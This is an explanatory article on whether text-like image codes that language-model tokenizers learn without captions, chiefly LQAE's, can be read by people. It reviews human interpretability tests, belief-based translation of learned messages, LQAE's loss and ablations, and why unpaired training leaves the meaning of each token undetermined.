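# Can text-like codes learned from images without captions be read by people?

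## What it means for people to read a code learned from images

A learned image code is a string of symbols that one computer program produces from a picture and another program can use to recover much of what the picture shows. In some systems the symbols are words from the vocabulary of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. These systems learn to choose the words without training on captioned pictures. The strings look like text, and other programs can use them, but a person who reads one usually cannot tell whether it came from a photo of a dog or of a coffee cup. This is a nuisance in a research demonstration but an obstacle in medicine, where somebody has to check a description before acting on it.

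### Tokens, codebooks and autoencoders

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, pieces of words, numbers and punctuation marks. The model represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training adjusts these lists so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar numbers. A neural network called an image encoder produces embeddings for images too, typically by cutting a picture into a grid of square patches and outputting one embedding per patch.

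An image embedding can be any list of numbers, but text is made from a finite set of tokens. Vector quantization maps each image embedding to the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a fixed list of embeddings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each embedding has two numbers, the codebook holds four words, and the encoder outputs (0.6, 0.5) for a patch showing a dog's ear.

| Codebook entry | Its embedding | Squared distance from (0.6, 0.5) |
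|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| river | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 |
| grass | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Nicholson | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

The ear becomes "Nicholson", and so does a neighbouring patch of fur at (0.65, 0.55). Patches to which the encoder gives similar numbers share a token, and the small difference between them is lost. The word's meaning plays no part in the calculation, which uses only the position of its numbers.

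What, then, makes the encoder put a dog's ear at (0.6, 0.5)? In an autoencoder the answer is reconstruction. The encoder turns the picture into a code, a second network (the decoder) tries to rebuild the picture from the code alone, and training adjusts both networks to shrink the difference between the original and the copy. That difference is the reconstruction loss. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the decoder returns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the loss is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For an autoencoder with a codebook, Liu, Yan and Abbeel (2023), in *Language Quantized AutoEncoders*, give the standard loss as

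$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}(h)-z\|^2 + \beta\,\|h-\mathrm{sg}(z)\|^2$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\hat{x}$ the copy, $h$ the encoder's output and $z$ the codebook entry nearest to it. The mark sg ("stop gradient") tells the training procedure to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. So the middle term moves codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs, the last term moves the encoder's outputs towards the entries, and $\beta$ sets how hard that last pull is. When the codebook is the vocabulary of a finished language model and has to stay as it is, the middle term drops out. None of the three terms rewards a word for suiting the picture.

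Liu and colleagues' system compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 colour values, into 256 tokens.

Paired data records which text belongs to which image, such as a million photos that each have a caption. Unpaired data is a set of images and a separate set of texts, with no record of which go together. Unpaired data is much easier to collect, since anyone can gather photos and books independently. But a system that learns only from unpaired data is never given an example that links the word "dog" to a picture of a dog.

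### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a code "text-like" may mean that it consists of real words, that the words form fluent text, or that the text is true of the image when the words carry their ordinary meanings. They may also mean that a machine can use the code, for instance to rebuild the image or sort it into a category. Three possible codes for a photo of a brown dog on grass show that a code can have some of these properties without the others.

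| Code | Real words | Fluent | True of the photo | Usable by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Newman Robinson Booth Nicholson Davis" | Yes | No | No | Yes, if dog photos regularly get such surnames |
| "The river runs slowly past the old mill." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if dog photos regularly get river sentences |
| "brown dog on grass" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for naming the animal, hardly for rebuilding the photo |

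The sample codes that Liu and colleagues print are full of surnames, mixed with dates and fragments of words. They use the river example themselves to show how far a code can stray from its picture. They also found that a large language model could classify images from such codes after a few labelled examples, so the codes have the fourth property without the third.

A code is readable here if a person who knows only the ordinary meanings of its words can tell from it what is in the image. Fluency is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. "Grass dog brown" is clumsy but readable, while the river sentence is good English but useless. It is arguably worse than the surnames, because a reader can't see from the sentence that anything is wrong. A readable code must be true, but a true code can still give the reader almost no information ("a picture with some colours in it"). A code's usefulness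 to a machine depends on the machine's task, and can even conflict with readability. For example, a decoder that has to restore the exact shade of the fur and the angle of the head needs details that no one would put in a four-word description.

Researchers can check a code's vocabulary and grammar without looking at the picture, but those checks don't measure whether people can read the code. The direct way to measure readability is to show people codes.

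### Picking the right image from the code

The most literal test is a guessing game. A participant sees one code and several images, and guesses which image produced the code. With $k$ images, chance accuracy is one in $k$, or 50% with two images and 10% with ten. The number of images therefore affects how many right answers it takes to make luck an unlikely explanation. In 20 trials with two images each, someone guessing blindly gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time. With ten images each, they get six or more right only about 1% of the time.

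The game's difficulty depends heavily on the wrong images. The word "animal", or any word that vaguely suggests fur, is enough to pick out a dog from a truck and a bowl of soup, but even an accurate, readable description may not be enough to pick it out from nine other brown dogs. Feedback can also inflate scores. A participant who is told the right answer after every trial may work out that "Nicholson" goes with dogs, and will then score well on a code that is still unreadable to everybody else. A high score also does not rule out confabulation, meaning a fluent statement that is false of the thing it describes, because a reader given "brown dog on grass beside a red car" will pick the dog photo even if there is no car in it. Finally, a high score does not show that the words carry everything the machine gets out of the code, which researchers check by rewriting the text in other words.

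### Predicting the code of a new image

The game can also run in the other direction. Participants study images that share a token, then predict whether, or where, the token will occur in a new image. Few people have run this test on word codes, but there is a good deal of work on the closest equivalent, visual features. A visual feature is a unit inside a vision model that responds strongly to some images and weakly to others, much like a token with no word attached.

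Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Participants saw nine images to which a unit responded most and nine to which it responded least, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more strongly. With photographs as examples, they got about 80% right for all nine models, compared with 50% by chance, and accuracy was no higher for larger models or larger training sets. But the new images in that version were the most extreme the researchers could find. When the new images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, which is still extreme, accuracy dropped steeply. So participants could get 80% right with a rather limited understanding of what the units respond to.

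Even the 50% baseline is unreliable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the same models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored above chance, with 60.0% on one model (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on the other (1,840 trials), because the least activating images showed what the unit did not respond to and let them choose by elimination. Measured from these baselines, the ranking of the two models reverses. The model with a raw score of 80% is 27 points above its baseline, while the model with 83% is only 23 points above. A two-way test of an image code needs the same kind of control, with the code scrambled or swapped for another image's, before a score of 58% can be interpreted.

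Colin and colleagues dropped the two-way choice for their main study. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal embeddings from a small number of active features, here 38 at a time out of several thousand. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Some participants clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to respond. Their median score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions fitted the images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. A model trained on category labels scored best on both clicking and agreement. The four more general-purpose models were the same size but scored lower. A model's performance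 on practical vision tasks did not predict how understandable its features were.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide. They gave DINOv2's features the highest confidence ratings, but the model came last on clicking and on agreement. This should worry anyone who judges an image code by whether examples of it seem to make sense.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a finer, numerical version of this test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They showed people five bird photos with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 16 patches, then had them fill in the scores for ten new photos. The correlation between predicted and real scores, which would be zero by chance, averaged 0.51 across the 16 usable participants for a feature that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. This is limited evidence, because the study had few participants and tested only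 two features, both chosen from among the most active. Most participants named "branches" and "water" without trouble but still disagreed widely about the scores, so naming a token is easier than knowing when the system will use it.

The same researchers offer some of the clearest evidence that reconstruction is the wrong measure of whether people can read a code. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the autoencoders recovered between 89% and 99% of the variation in the embeddings. The researchers also used an automated stand-in for the human test, in which a language model writes the explanation and predicts the scores. Its correlation was never above 0.43 on average, and in the worst case it was 0.02. The stand-in is only roughly calibrated, since its correlation with human scores was 0.62 over 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

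People can succeed at predicting a code without being able to read it in the strict sense. The participants have seen examples, and from nine photos of dogs marked "Nicholson" anyone can infer that the next dog will be "Nicholson" too. This kind of test measures whether a token has a consistent use that people can pick up. A token needs one to be readable, but someone who saw only the word "Nicholson" would not know that it refers to dogs.

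### Spotting the intruder

The third test comes from the study of written documents. A topic model is a program that sorts the words of a large collection of documents into "topics", each a list of words with probabilities, without being given the topics in advance. Researchers used to judge such models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and assumed that the topics made sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption on people. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added one word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, shuffled the six, and asked which did not belong. Random guessing would be right one time in six. In {dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow}, almost everyone picks "apple". A second task showed people the opening of a document with four topics, three of which the model had assigned to it, and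 asked which topic did not belong. Random guessing would be right one time in four.

Eight people did each task. One model had put "taxis" in a topic with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and seven of the eight people picked it as the intruder. Of three kinds of topic model, the one that usually predicted unseen documents best produced the topics that people found least coherent. Across all the models, better prediction went with slightly worse human scores. Chang and colleagues suspect that the better predictors' finer-grained topics are less useful to people.

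For an image code, the natural version of the test shows people five images whose codes contain "Nicholson" and one whose code does not, and asks them to pick the odd one out. If they succeed far more than one time in six, the token groups images that people see as belonging together. The result depends on the intruder, because five loosely related outdoor scenes look like a tight group next to a close-up of a keyboard. It also depends on what participants notice, which may be the green background and not the dog. The test doesn't check whether the word describes the images, so a code in which "Nicholson" marked every dog and nothing else would get a perfect score. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their documents before training, because early participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to judge them, and doing the same to the surname codes would leave almost nothing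 to read.

All of this takes time and money, so some researchers try to do without new participants. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) matches features to concepts that people have already marked in images, then checks each match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature is matched to a red beak, changing only the beak should change the feature in the expected direction. The same check would work for a token, but the method can only find concepts on the annotators' list.

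### Translating a code by the beliefs it produces

If "Nicholson" really did mark every dog and nothing else, we might say that it means "dog" in this code. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) makes that idea exact for pairs of programs that learn to cooperate in a game by exchanging lists of numbers, and so develop a private protocol, which the paper calls neuralese. Nobody is bilingual in neuralese and English, so there are no translated texts to learn from. The paper proposes that two messages mean the same thing if they leave a listener with the same beliefs about what the speaker saw.

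For images the calculation goes like this. Take four equally likely pictures: a brown dog, a black dog, a cat and a river. The encoder writes "Nicholson" for both dogs and for nothing else, so a listener who knows the encoder's habits and receives "Nicholson" should believe in each dog with probability ½ and rule out the rest. Now do the same for English words, given how people use them. "Dog" produces the same beliefs. "Animal" spreads them over three pictures at ⅓ each. "River" puts everything on the one picture that "Nicholson" excludes. To compare beliefs, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

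$$D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta') = \sum_x \beta(x)\,\log\frac{\beta(x)}{\beta'(x)}$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the probability that the listener gives to picture $x$ after the code and $\beta'(x)$ the probability after the candidate translation. It is zero for "dog", log 1.5 or about 0.41 for "animal", and infinite for "river". The best translation is the phrase with the smallest divergence, averaged over the situations in which the message is likely to occur. (In a game the listener also sees something of its own, which enters both beliefs.)

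Matching beliefs differs from looking words up in two ways. First, an English dictionary lists "Nicholson" as a surname, but the encoder does not use it as one. Second, a bilingual dictionary built by the usual statistical method would translate "Nicholson" as whatever people most often say in the situations where the code contains it. If most people say "photo" when shown any of the four pictures, "photo" becomes the translation, even though the listener learns nothing from it about which picture is meant (a divergence of log 2, about 0.69). Matching beliefs finds "dog" even if people rarely say it.

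Giving the listener the right belief is also different from getting the listener to act correctly. In an example from the paper, one language has a name for every shape and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the *size* of the shape. "Many" comes closest to the belief that "hexagon" conveys. But suppose the hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Then "few" gets the right lever pulled, so a translator designed only for results would say "few" and leave the listener with a false picture of the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs over results because they wanted people to understand the system. If the average divergence is at most $D$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this choice lowers the expected reward by no more than $\sqrt{2D}$.

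They tested the method with a version of the guessing game. A listener received a translated message and two candidates, and had to say which one the speaker had seen.

| Game | Matching beliefs | Most frequent companion | Random translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Photos of birds | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Driving in fog | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The listener in these trials was a simple model fitted to human descriptions. It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving. The scores in *Translating Neuralese* are therefore good evidence that belief matching beats co-occurrence, but weaker evidence of how well a person would do. With this listener, the translated messages worked about as well as human descriptions on colours and birds (0.83 and 0.77). Driving, where a message may be about a position, a plan or a warning, was much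 harder.

Belief matching still requires paired data when applied to image codes, though for explaining the code rather than training it. The encoder can write codes for any number of pictures, but the method also requires knowing which words people use for which pictures. For birds, that knowledge came from a collection of photos with human descriptions. The method produces a glossary, with entries such as "Nicholson = dog", that lets a person follow the code without making the code itself any more readable.

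A glossary of single tokens may also be too simple. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, paired learned messages with human phrases that are true of the same objects, and found simple transformations of the message vectors that correspond to "not", "and" and "or". If image codes have similar structure, the meaning of "Nicholson" could depend on the tokens around it, and a reader would need something closer to a grammar than a word list.

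## Encoding an image as language-model tokens without captions

The codes full of surnames come from the Language-Quantized AutoEncoder (LQAE), which Liu and colleagues described in a February 2023 preprint and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted a language model to work with pictures without the millions of captioned images that such systems usually need. LQAE takes its codebook from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learned from text alone by filling in hidden words. The question of whether people could ever read such codes dates from their paper.

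### From picture to words and back

LQAE has five stages. Training changes only the image encoder and the image decoder, and everything in between stays as it is.

| Stage | What comes out | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 256 embeddings, one per patch | Yes |
| Lookup in RoBERTa's codebook | 256 tokens | No |
| Masking | About 128 tokens and 128 gaps | No |
| RoBERTa | 256 new embeddings | No |
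| Image decoder | A picture of 256 by 256 pixels | Yes |

The encoder cuts the picture into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and turns every patch into an embedding of 768 numbers. It is a vision transformer, a neural network that mixes information from all the patches before it outputs the embeddings. The embedding for a patch showing a dog's ear can therefore depend on the nose or on the lawn in the background, so the word assigned to that patch may not describe the ear.

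RoBERTa's word embeddings also have 768 numbers, so the system can compare them with the encoder's output and pick the nearest. It first scales every embedding to length one, so that only direction counts. In the invented example of the ear at (0.6, 0.5), "Nicholson" is still the nearest word after scaling, but "grass" (squared distance 0.05) becomes closer than "dog" (0.22) because its short embedding points in nearly the same direction as the ear's.

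The codebook has about 50,000 tokens. Specifying one takes just under 16 bits, so the whole code holds at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about a 400th of the uncompressed picture. That is enough for a paragraph of English describing the picture, but nothing in the lookup makes the tokens more likely to form one.

The lookup also makes training harder. Training calculates how a small change in each number would change the error. A small change in an embedding usually leaves the nearest word the same, so the calculated effect is zero and the encoder would learn nothing. Like other autoencoders with a codebook, LQAE avoids this with a "straight-through estimator", which passes corrections from the decoder back to the encoder as if the lookup had left the embedding unchanged.

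Liu and colleagues added the masking and RoBERTa because a codebook of words doesn't ensure that the chosen words go together. The system hides about half of the 256 tokens and gives RoBERTa the rest. RoBERTa computes a new embedding for every position, including the hidden ones, using what it has learned about which words occur together. The decoder then has to rebuild the picture from these embeddings alone. Liu and colleagues hoped that text-like codes would allow better reconstructions than other codes, because RoBERTa can fill in many of the gaps in a code that resembles English, which gives the decoder more information.

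The order of the tokens makes it hard for a code to resemble English, though. RoBERTa processes them as one line of text, but they come from a grid, so vertically adjacent patches end up 16 tokens apart. Even if every patch got the right word, the result would be something like "grass grass dog dog dog grass". People could read that, but it is very different from the text RoBERTa learned from.

Liu and colleagues trained LQAE's encoder and decoder on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos sorted into 1,000 categories, without using the category labels. They made 100 passes through the collection on 128 of Google's TPU chips. They used no separate text data, so all of LQAE's information about language comes from RoBERTa.

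### The loss and its misprinted sign

With the default weights filled in, the loss that Liu and colleagues print is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + 0.005\,\|h-\mathrm{sg}(z)\|^2 + 0.001\,\log p(z\mid z_m)$$

The first two terms, for reconstruction and for pulling the encoder's outputs towards the codebook, come from the standard loss, and the third is new. In it, $z_m$ is the code after masking, and $p(z\mid z_m)$ is the probability that RoBERTa gives to the real tokens when it sees only the masked code. Liu and colleagues chose the two small weights by trying different values.

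The plus sign in front of the third term must be a mistake. The logarithm of a probability falls as the probability falls. If RoBERTa gives a hidden token a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is −0.69, and at 0.01 it is −4.61. Training minimises the loss, so a plus sign would favour tokens to which RoBERTa gives a lower probability, making the codes harder for RoBERTa to predict. Liu and colleagues describe the term as the standard loss for training models like RoBERTa, which is $-\log p(z\mid z_m)$, so the formula should end in $-\,0.001\log p(z\mid z_m)$.

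The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both have the plus sign, but the error is probably only in the formula. One experiment raised the weight from 0.001 to 1. With the wrong sign, the system could then have greatly reduced its loss by producing codes to which RoBERTa assigned very low probability, even if it reconstructed the image less accurately. Instead, the version with weight 1 had the best classification accuracy of all the variants tested.

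Even with the right sign, the third term can at most make the code fluent, because RoBERTa receives only the code and not the image. "The river runs slowly past the old mill" would do well on this term whether the photo showed a mill or a dog.

### What the codes look like

Liu and colleagues print four images, picked at random from ImageNet, next to their codes. None of the codes is close to fluent. One contains the run "Booth 1952 1952 Andrew rye McD Nicholson". Another has "Jarrett Jarrett911 Jarrett Samantha Jarrett Burke Mitchell", and "Jarrett" occurs seven times in that part of the code. The repetition may come from a plain stretch of background. It also suits the language term, since a missing token in a row of Jarretts is easy to predict.

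The code with the Jarretts also contains "Columbia Smooth Elliott paith pul cafe aroma", with "cocoa", "Coffee" and "Colombia" nearby. A reader might well guess that the picture shows a cup of coffee. But the same code includes "Juventus", "Kosovo", "Chrysler" and several mentions of cannabis, and a reader has no way to tell which of its 256 tokens describe the picture. Even the coffee words may be unrelated to it, because LQAE favours tokens that help RoBERTa predict their neighbours, and words from one theme do that whatever the photo shows. The guessing game from the previous section could show whether people can learn anything from these clusters, but Liu and colleagues report no test with human readers.

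Many of the tokens could not be read under any correspondence, because they are not words. RoBERTa's vocabulary includes word fragments such as "ooth", which appears five times in one code apart from the surname "Booth" and has no ordinary meaning that could describe a picture, rightly or wrongly. *FACE* (2025), a later system in a different field, avoids this problem. It turns the embeddings of a recommender system, which suggests products or films to users, into words from a language model's vocabulary. Its codebook contains only whole words that carry some meaning, selected with the help of a large corpus of American English. The same filter would have removed "ooth" and "paith" from LQAE's codes, but the encoder could still have assigned "tobacco" to a picture of a dog.

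### Classifying pictures from their codes

To test how much information the codes carry, Liu and colleagues used them to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. They gave each picture's tokens to RoBERTa, collected the embeddings from its intermediate layers, and trained a linear classifier on them. This classifier multiplies each number in the embeddings by a learned weight, adds up the results for each category, and picks the one with the highest total. The classifier is deliberately weak, so if it does well, that is mostly because of the information in the embeddings.

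The classifier was right for 35.6% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. It clearly beat the same kind of classifier using features from an ordinary autoencoder with a learned codebook and no language model. That comparison slightly favors LQAE, because RoBERTa has several layers, each with different embeddings, while the ordinary autoencoder has one set of features. Liu and colleagues copied that set until both classifiers had equally many weights, but the copies add no information. In the preprint, they described LQAE as "far from state-of-the-arts" and explained that they had not built it to do well on any specific task. They dropped the remark from the NeurIPS version.

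The classifier's 35.6% score is good evidence that the codes group pictures in a way related to what they show, but it is no evidence that a person could read them. The classifier learned from ImageNet's labels which numbers go with which category, much as a participant who gets feedback can learn that "Nicholson" goes with dogs. It also never uses a token's spelling, so swapping the printed names of all the tokens without changing their embeddings would make the strings look completely different, and the classifier would still get the same score.

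### What the language model contributes

Liu and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the accuracy again.

| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Default | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa with random weights | 11.8% |
| Language loss removed (weight 0) | 34.8% |
| Language loss at weight 1 | 36.9% |
| No scaling of embeddings to length one | 30.3% |
| Extra term to even out the use of tokens | 30.7% |
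| RoBERTa's output replaced by the nearest word embeddings before decoding | 34.8% |

The biggest drop, from 35.6% to 11.8%, came from replacing the trained RoBERTa with one whose weights were random. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the system needs prior knowledge of language. But RoBERTa both helps to shape the codes during training and supplies the features for the classifier afterwards. A random network would probably supply worse features even if the codes were equally good, so the drop overstates the effect on the codes. There does seem to be some effect, because GPT-3, which received only the tokens, also did far worse with the codes from the random version.

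So a trained language model helps to make codes that other language models can use. Neither score measures whether it also brings the words closer to their ordinary meanings. The 11.8% score is more than a hundred times what blind guessing would achieve, and the network behind it had learned nothing about English or any other language. A code can evidently carry a fair amount of information about a picture without any linguistic knowledge.

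The language loss, the only part of the loss that directly rewards text-like codes, hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy was 34.8% without it, 35.6% at the default weight and 36.9% at a weight a thousand times larger. Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the 0.8-point gain from adding the loss at its default weight could be noise. At weight 1, the codes were less useful to GPT-3. They conclude that reconstruction alone is enough for the system to learn to map images to text.

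This is true if "text" means a string of tokens from RoBERTa's vocabulary, but the codebook guarantees that before any training starts. The result is discouraging for human readability, though not conclusive. Even without the loss, RoBERTa still sits between the code and the decoder, so some pressure towards predictable codes remains. A more readable code also isn't necessarily easier to classify. The codes at weight 1 might look more like English than the others, but Liu and colleagues don't show codes for different weights side by side, so we can't tell.

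The amount of masking mattered more. Models like RoBERTa are normally trained with 15% of the tokens masked, but Liu and colleagues got the best results from LQAE with about 50% masked, whether they used the linear classifier or GPT-3. One likely reason is that heavy masking forces the encoder to repeat information across tokens. When half of the tokens are masked, a detail encoded in a single token is lost half of the time, while a detail repeated in four tokens is lost only about one time in sixteen.

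Repetition helps a decoder and doesn't much hinder a reader, as long as each token means something by itself. But the encoder can also spread a detail across several tokens so that none of them stands for it alone, and then a glossary with entries like "Nicholson = dog" would fail. Heavy masking also makes RoBERTa's task very different from the one it was trained on. When half of the tokens are missing and the rest are surnames and fragments, it is unclear how much of RoBERTa's knowledge of English still applies.

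The drop to 30.7% came from a term that many autoencoders use to avoid relying on a few tokens. Liu and colleagues suspect that the term mainly helps when the codebook can change, and LQAE's codebook is fixed. The term would also be an odd choice for a readable code, because people describe most photos with a fairly small set of common words. A code that used "Kosovo" as often as "grass" would describe many pictures incorrectly.

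### Later tests of word codebooks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) soon tried to improve on LQAE. In *SPAE*, they wrote that LQAE's tokens "seldom contain semantic concepts in an image". They give no count to support this remark, which appears in their review of earlier work, but one of their own experiments is relevant to it. They replaced the learned codebook of an image tokenizer with frozen word embeddings from PaLM 2, a large language model from Google. The tokenizer had neither masking nor a language model in the middle, so the experiment isolates the effect of using real words.

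Replacing the learned codebook with one made of words did not make the tokens more meaningful to a language model. Yu and colleagues gave the model one labelled example from each of five categories and asked it to classify a new picture from its tokens. It was right 19.5% of the time with the word codebook and 19.6% with the learned one, while guessing would give 20%. The word codebook also made the rebuilt pictures worse, raising their FID score from 5.48 to 7.44. FID measures how far the statistics of rebuilt pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. When the researchers added guidance from CLIP, a model that had learned from captioned images which texts fit which pictures, classification accuracy rose to 46.2%.

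In *Beyond Text*, Zhu, Wei and Lu (2024) rebuilt LQAE with the vocabulary of LLaMA 2, a newer language model, and compared it with three other tokenizers. In each test, the language model had to repair a damaged picture, such as one that was blurred or missing a piece, by predicting its tokens. LQAE came last in 28 of 30 comparisons. These tests measure how well a language model can continue the codes and how well the decoder can turn them into pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether people can read the codes.

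Zhu and colleagues also say that words match pictures poorly in LQAE and SPAE because visual features and word embeddings are too different. Such a gap would make the right word harder to reach. A simpler explanation for LQAE is that no term in its loss pulls the encoder towards the right word.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *LangMamba*, which uses a codebook of words in a system that removes noise from CT scans. Citing LQAE, they warn that tokens found this way "are random and may not be interpretable by humans". They are right that people may not be able to interpret the tokens, but "random" is too strong. Although the relation between a token's use and its dictionary meaning is arbitrary, LQAE gives similar tokens to similar patches, and a classifier could not get 35.6% accuracy on 1,000 categories from random tokens.

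Chen and colleagues addressed LQAE's unreadable codes by adding guidance from a medical version of CLIP, and Zhu and colleagues also use CLIP. *Vision as a Dialect* (2025) starts its tokenizer's codebook from a language model's embeddings, but trains the tokenizer with SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. The usual response has therefore been to give up what made LQAE interesting, its use of no captions at any stage.

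### What Liu and colleagues concede

Liu and colleagues report in their results that people cannot interpret the codes. Their description of the method also notes that a picture of a dog may get a "text representation describing something totally unrelated such as rivers". In two places, however, the NeurIPS version makes the codes sound closer to language than the preprint does.

First, the reason for putting RoBERTa in the middle changed. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues worried that without it the text might not be "coherent". In the NeurIPS version, they worried that it might not fit "natural language semantics". Coherence concerns whether the words go together, and semantics concerns what they mean, so the new wording suggests a bigger achievement, but they added no new experiment on the meaning of the words.

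The second change adds a sentence, right after the remark about rivers, that describes the features the codes provide as "interpretable when few-shot prompted with a large language model". This uses "interpretable" in an unusual sense, since a language model could sort pictures just as well from codes that misled every human reader.

The numbers are nearly the same in the preprint and the NeurIPS version. The ablation results are identical, and the NeurIPS version adds some comparisons for the linear classifier and a test on answering questions about pictures. The one discrepancy is in how many labelled examples the system needs when someone uses it. Liu and colleagues give the number as "at most 5" in the preprint and "as few as 1-10 image-text pairs" in the NeurIPS abstract. They probably counted differently, since five examples from each of two categories make ten.

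Both versions end with the same limitation. Liu and colleagues tried to tie the codes to ordinary meanings by giving GPT a few pictures' codes with the correct labels, which they call realigning the representation. They concede that even then "the text may still not be human interpretable", and that this could matter a great deal in fields like healthcare. The concession could have been stronger, because the labelled examples go into GPT's prompt and don't affect LQAE's encoder. The 256 tokens for any given picture are therefore the same after realignment and just as unreadable, even if GPT answers with a plain English label.

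Liu and colleagues expected larger language models and larger image networks to improve the results "significantly", but said they had lacked the computing power to try. A larger language model would be better able to assess whether a string resembles English, but it would still have no picture to compare the string with, and the term that depends on this assessment made almost no difference in the small version. They attribute the problem to the possibility that, when a system matches images to text without pairs, more than one way of matching them may be optimal. Extra computing power would not obviously change that.

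## Why matching images to text does not settle what each token means

Liu and colleagues attribute LQAE's unreadable codes to the possibility that several ways of matching images to text are equally good, but they don't discuss when that happens. One reason it can happen is that reconstruction does not depend on which word stands for which content. Collections of images can also have symmetries that let a wrong correspondence match the statistics of text as well as the right one. If images and texts cover their subjects in different proportions, a wrong correspondence can even match the statistics better than the right one.

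### Relabelling the tokens

Suppose an autoencoder has only three tokens. Its encoder $E$ writes "dog" for dogs, "coffee" for cups of coffee and "river" for rivers, and its decoder $D$ draws the matching picture. Now reshuffle the words, so that dogs become "river", coffee becomes "dog" and rivers become "coffee", and adjust the decoder so that it draws a dog when it receives "river", and so on. If $\pi$ is the reshuffle and $\pi^{-1}$ undoes it, then for every picture $x$

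$$D(\pi^{-1}(\pi(E(x)))) = D(E(x))$$

Every copy and the reconstruction loss are the same as before, but a reader with a dictionary, who was right about every picture under the old code, is now wrong about all of them. Three tokens allow six such codes. With the 50,000 or so tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary, the number of possible codes has more than 200,000 digits, and reconstruction loss does not favor the one with the ordinary meanings.

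Some of these codes are easier to learn than others. Similar patches usually get the same word or neighbouring words in the codebook, so training is unlikely to produce a random reshuffle, which scatters those neighbours. But a reshuffle that moves whole neighbourhoods together, such as all the animal words to the region of the surnames, keeps similar patches together and is just as misleading.

LQAE also has a frozen language model between the encoder and the decoder, which breaks the exact tie between codes. Suppose half the photos show a dog on grass and half show a fish in water, and the code has one word for the animal and one for the place. The language model predicts the place word from the animal word. It gives "grass" a probability of 0.5 after "dog" and 0.05 after "fish", and "water" a probability of 0.5 after "fish" and 0.1 after "dog". The language loss is the negative logarithm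 of the probability it gives the place word, averaged over the photos.

| Code for the dog photos | Code for the fish photos | Average language loss | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, grass | fish, water | 0.69 | Everything |
| fish, water | dog, grass | 0.69 | Nothing |
| fish, grass | dog, water | 2.65 | The places |
| dog, water | fish, grass | 2.65 | The animals |

The language model penalises the two half-true codes because fish on grass are rare in text. But it cannot distinguish the true code from the completely false one, because both produce the same two strings with the same frequencies. Having the model fill in hidden tokens for the decoder doesn't help either. Given "fish", it will predict "water" whether the photo showed a fish or a dog, and a decoder that has learned to draw a lawn for "water" will do as well as one that draws water.

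Even the penalty LQAE places on the half-true codes is weak. At the default weight of 0.001, the gap of 1.96 between the losses adds only about 0.002 to the total loss.

### Symmetries that alignment cannot detect

The fish and the dogs could trade places because the two halves of the collection had the same structure. Research on distribution alignment describes this problem more generally. In that research, a system learns to map images to outputs that collectively resemble the texts. Most of this work is on translating between two kinds of images, but the same argument applies to text.

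The best-known system is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It can turn horses into zebras after training on a set of horse photos and a separate set of zebra photos. One network translates, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated zebras from real ones. The translator has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Zhu, Park and colleagues acknowledged that this test is weak, because a large enough network can map the inputs to "any random permutation of images in the target domain" and still match the target distribution.

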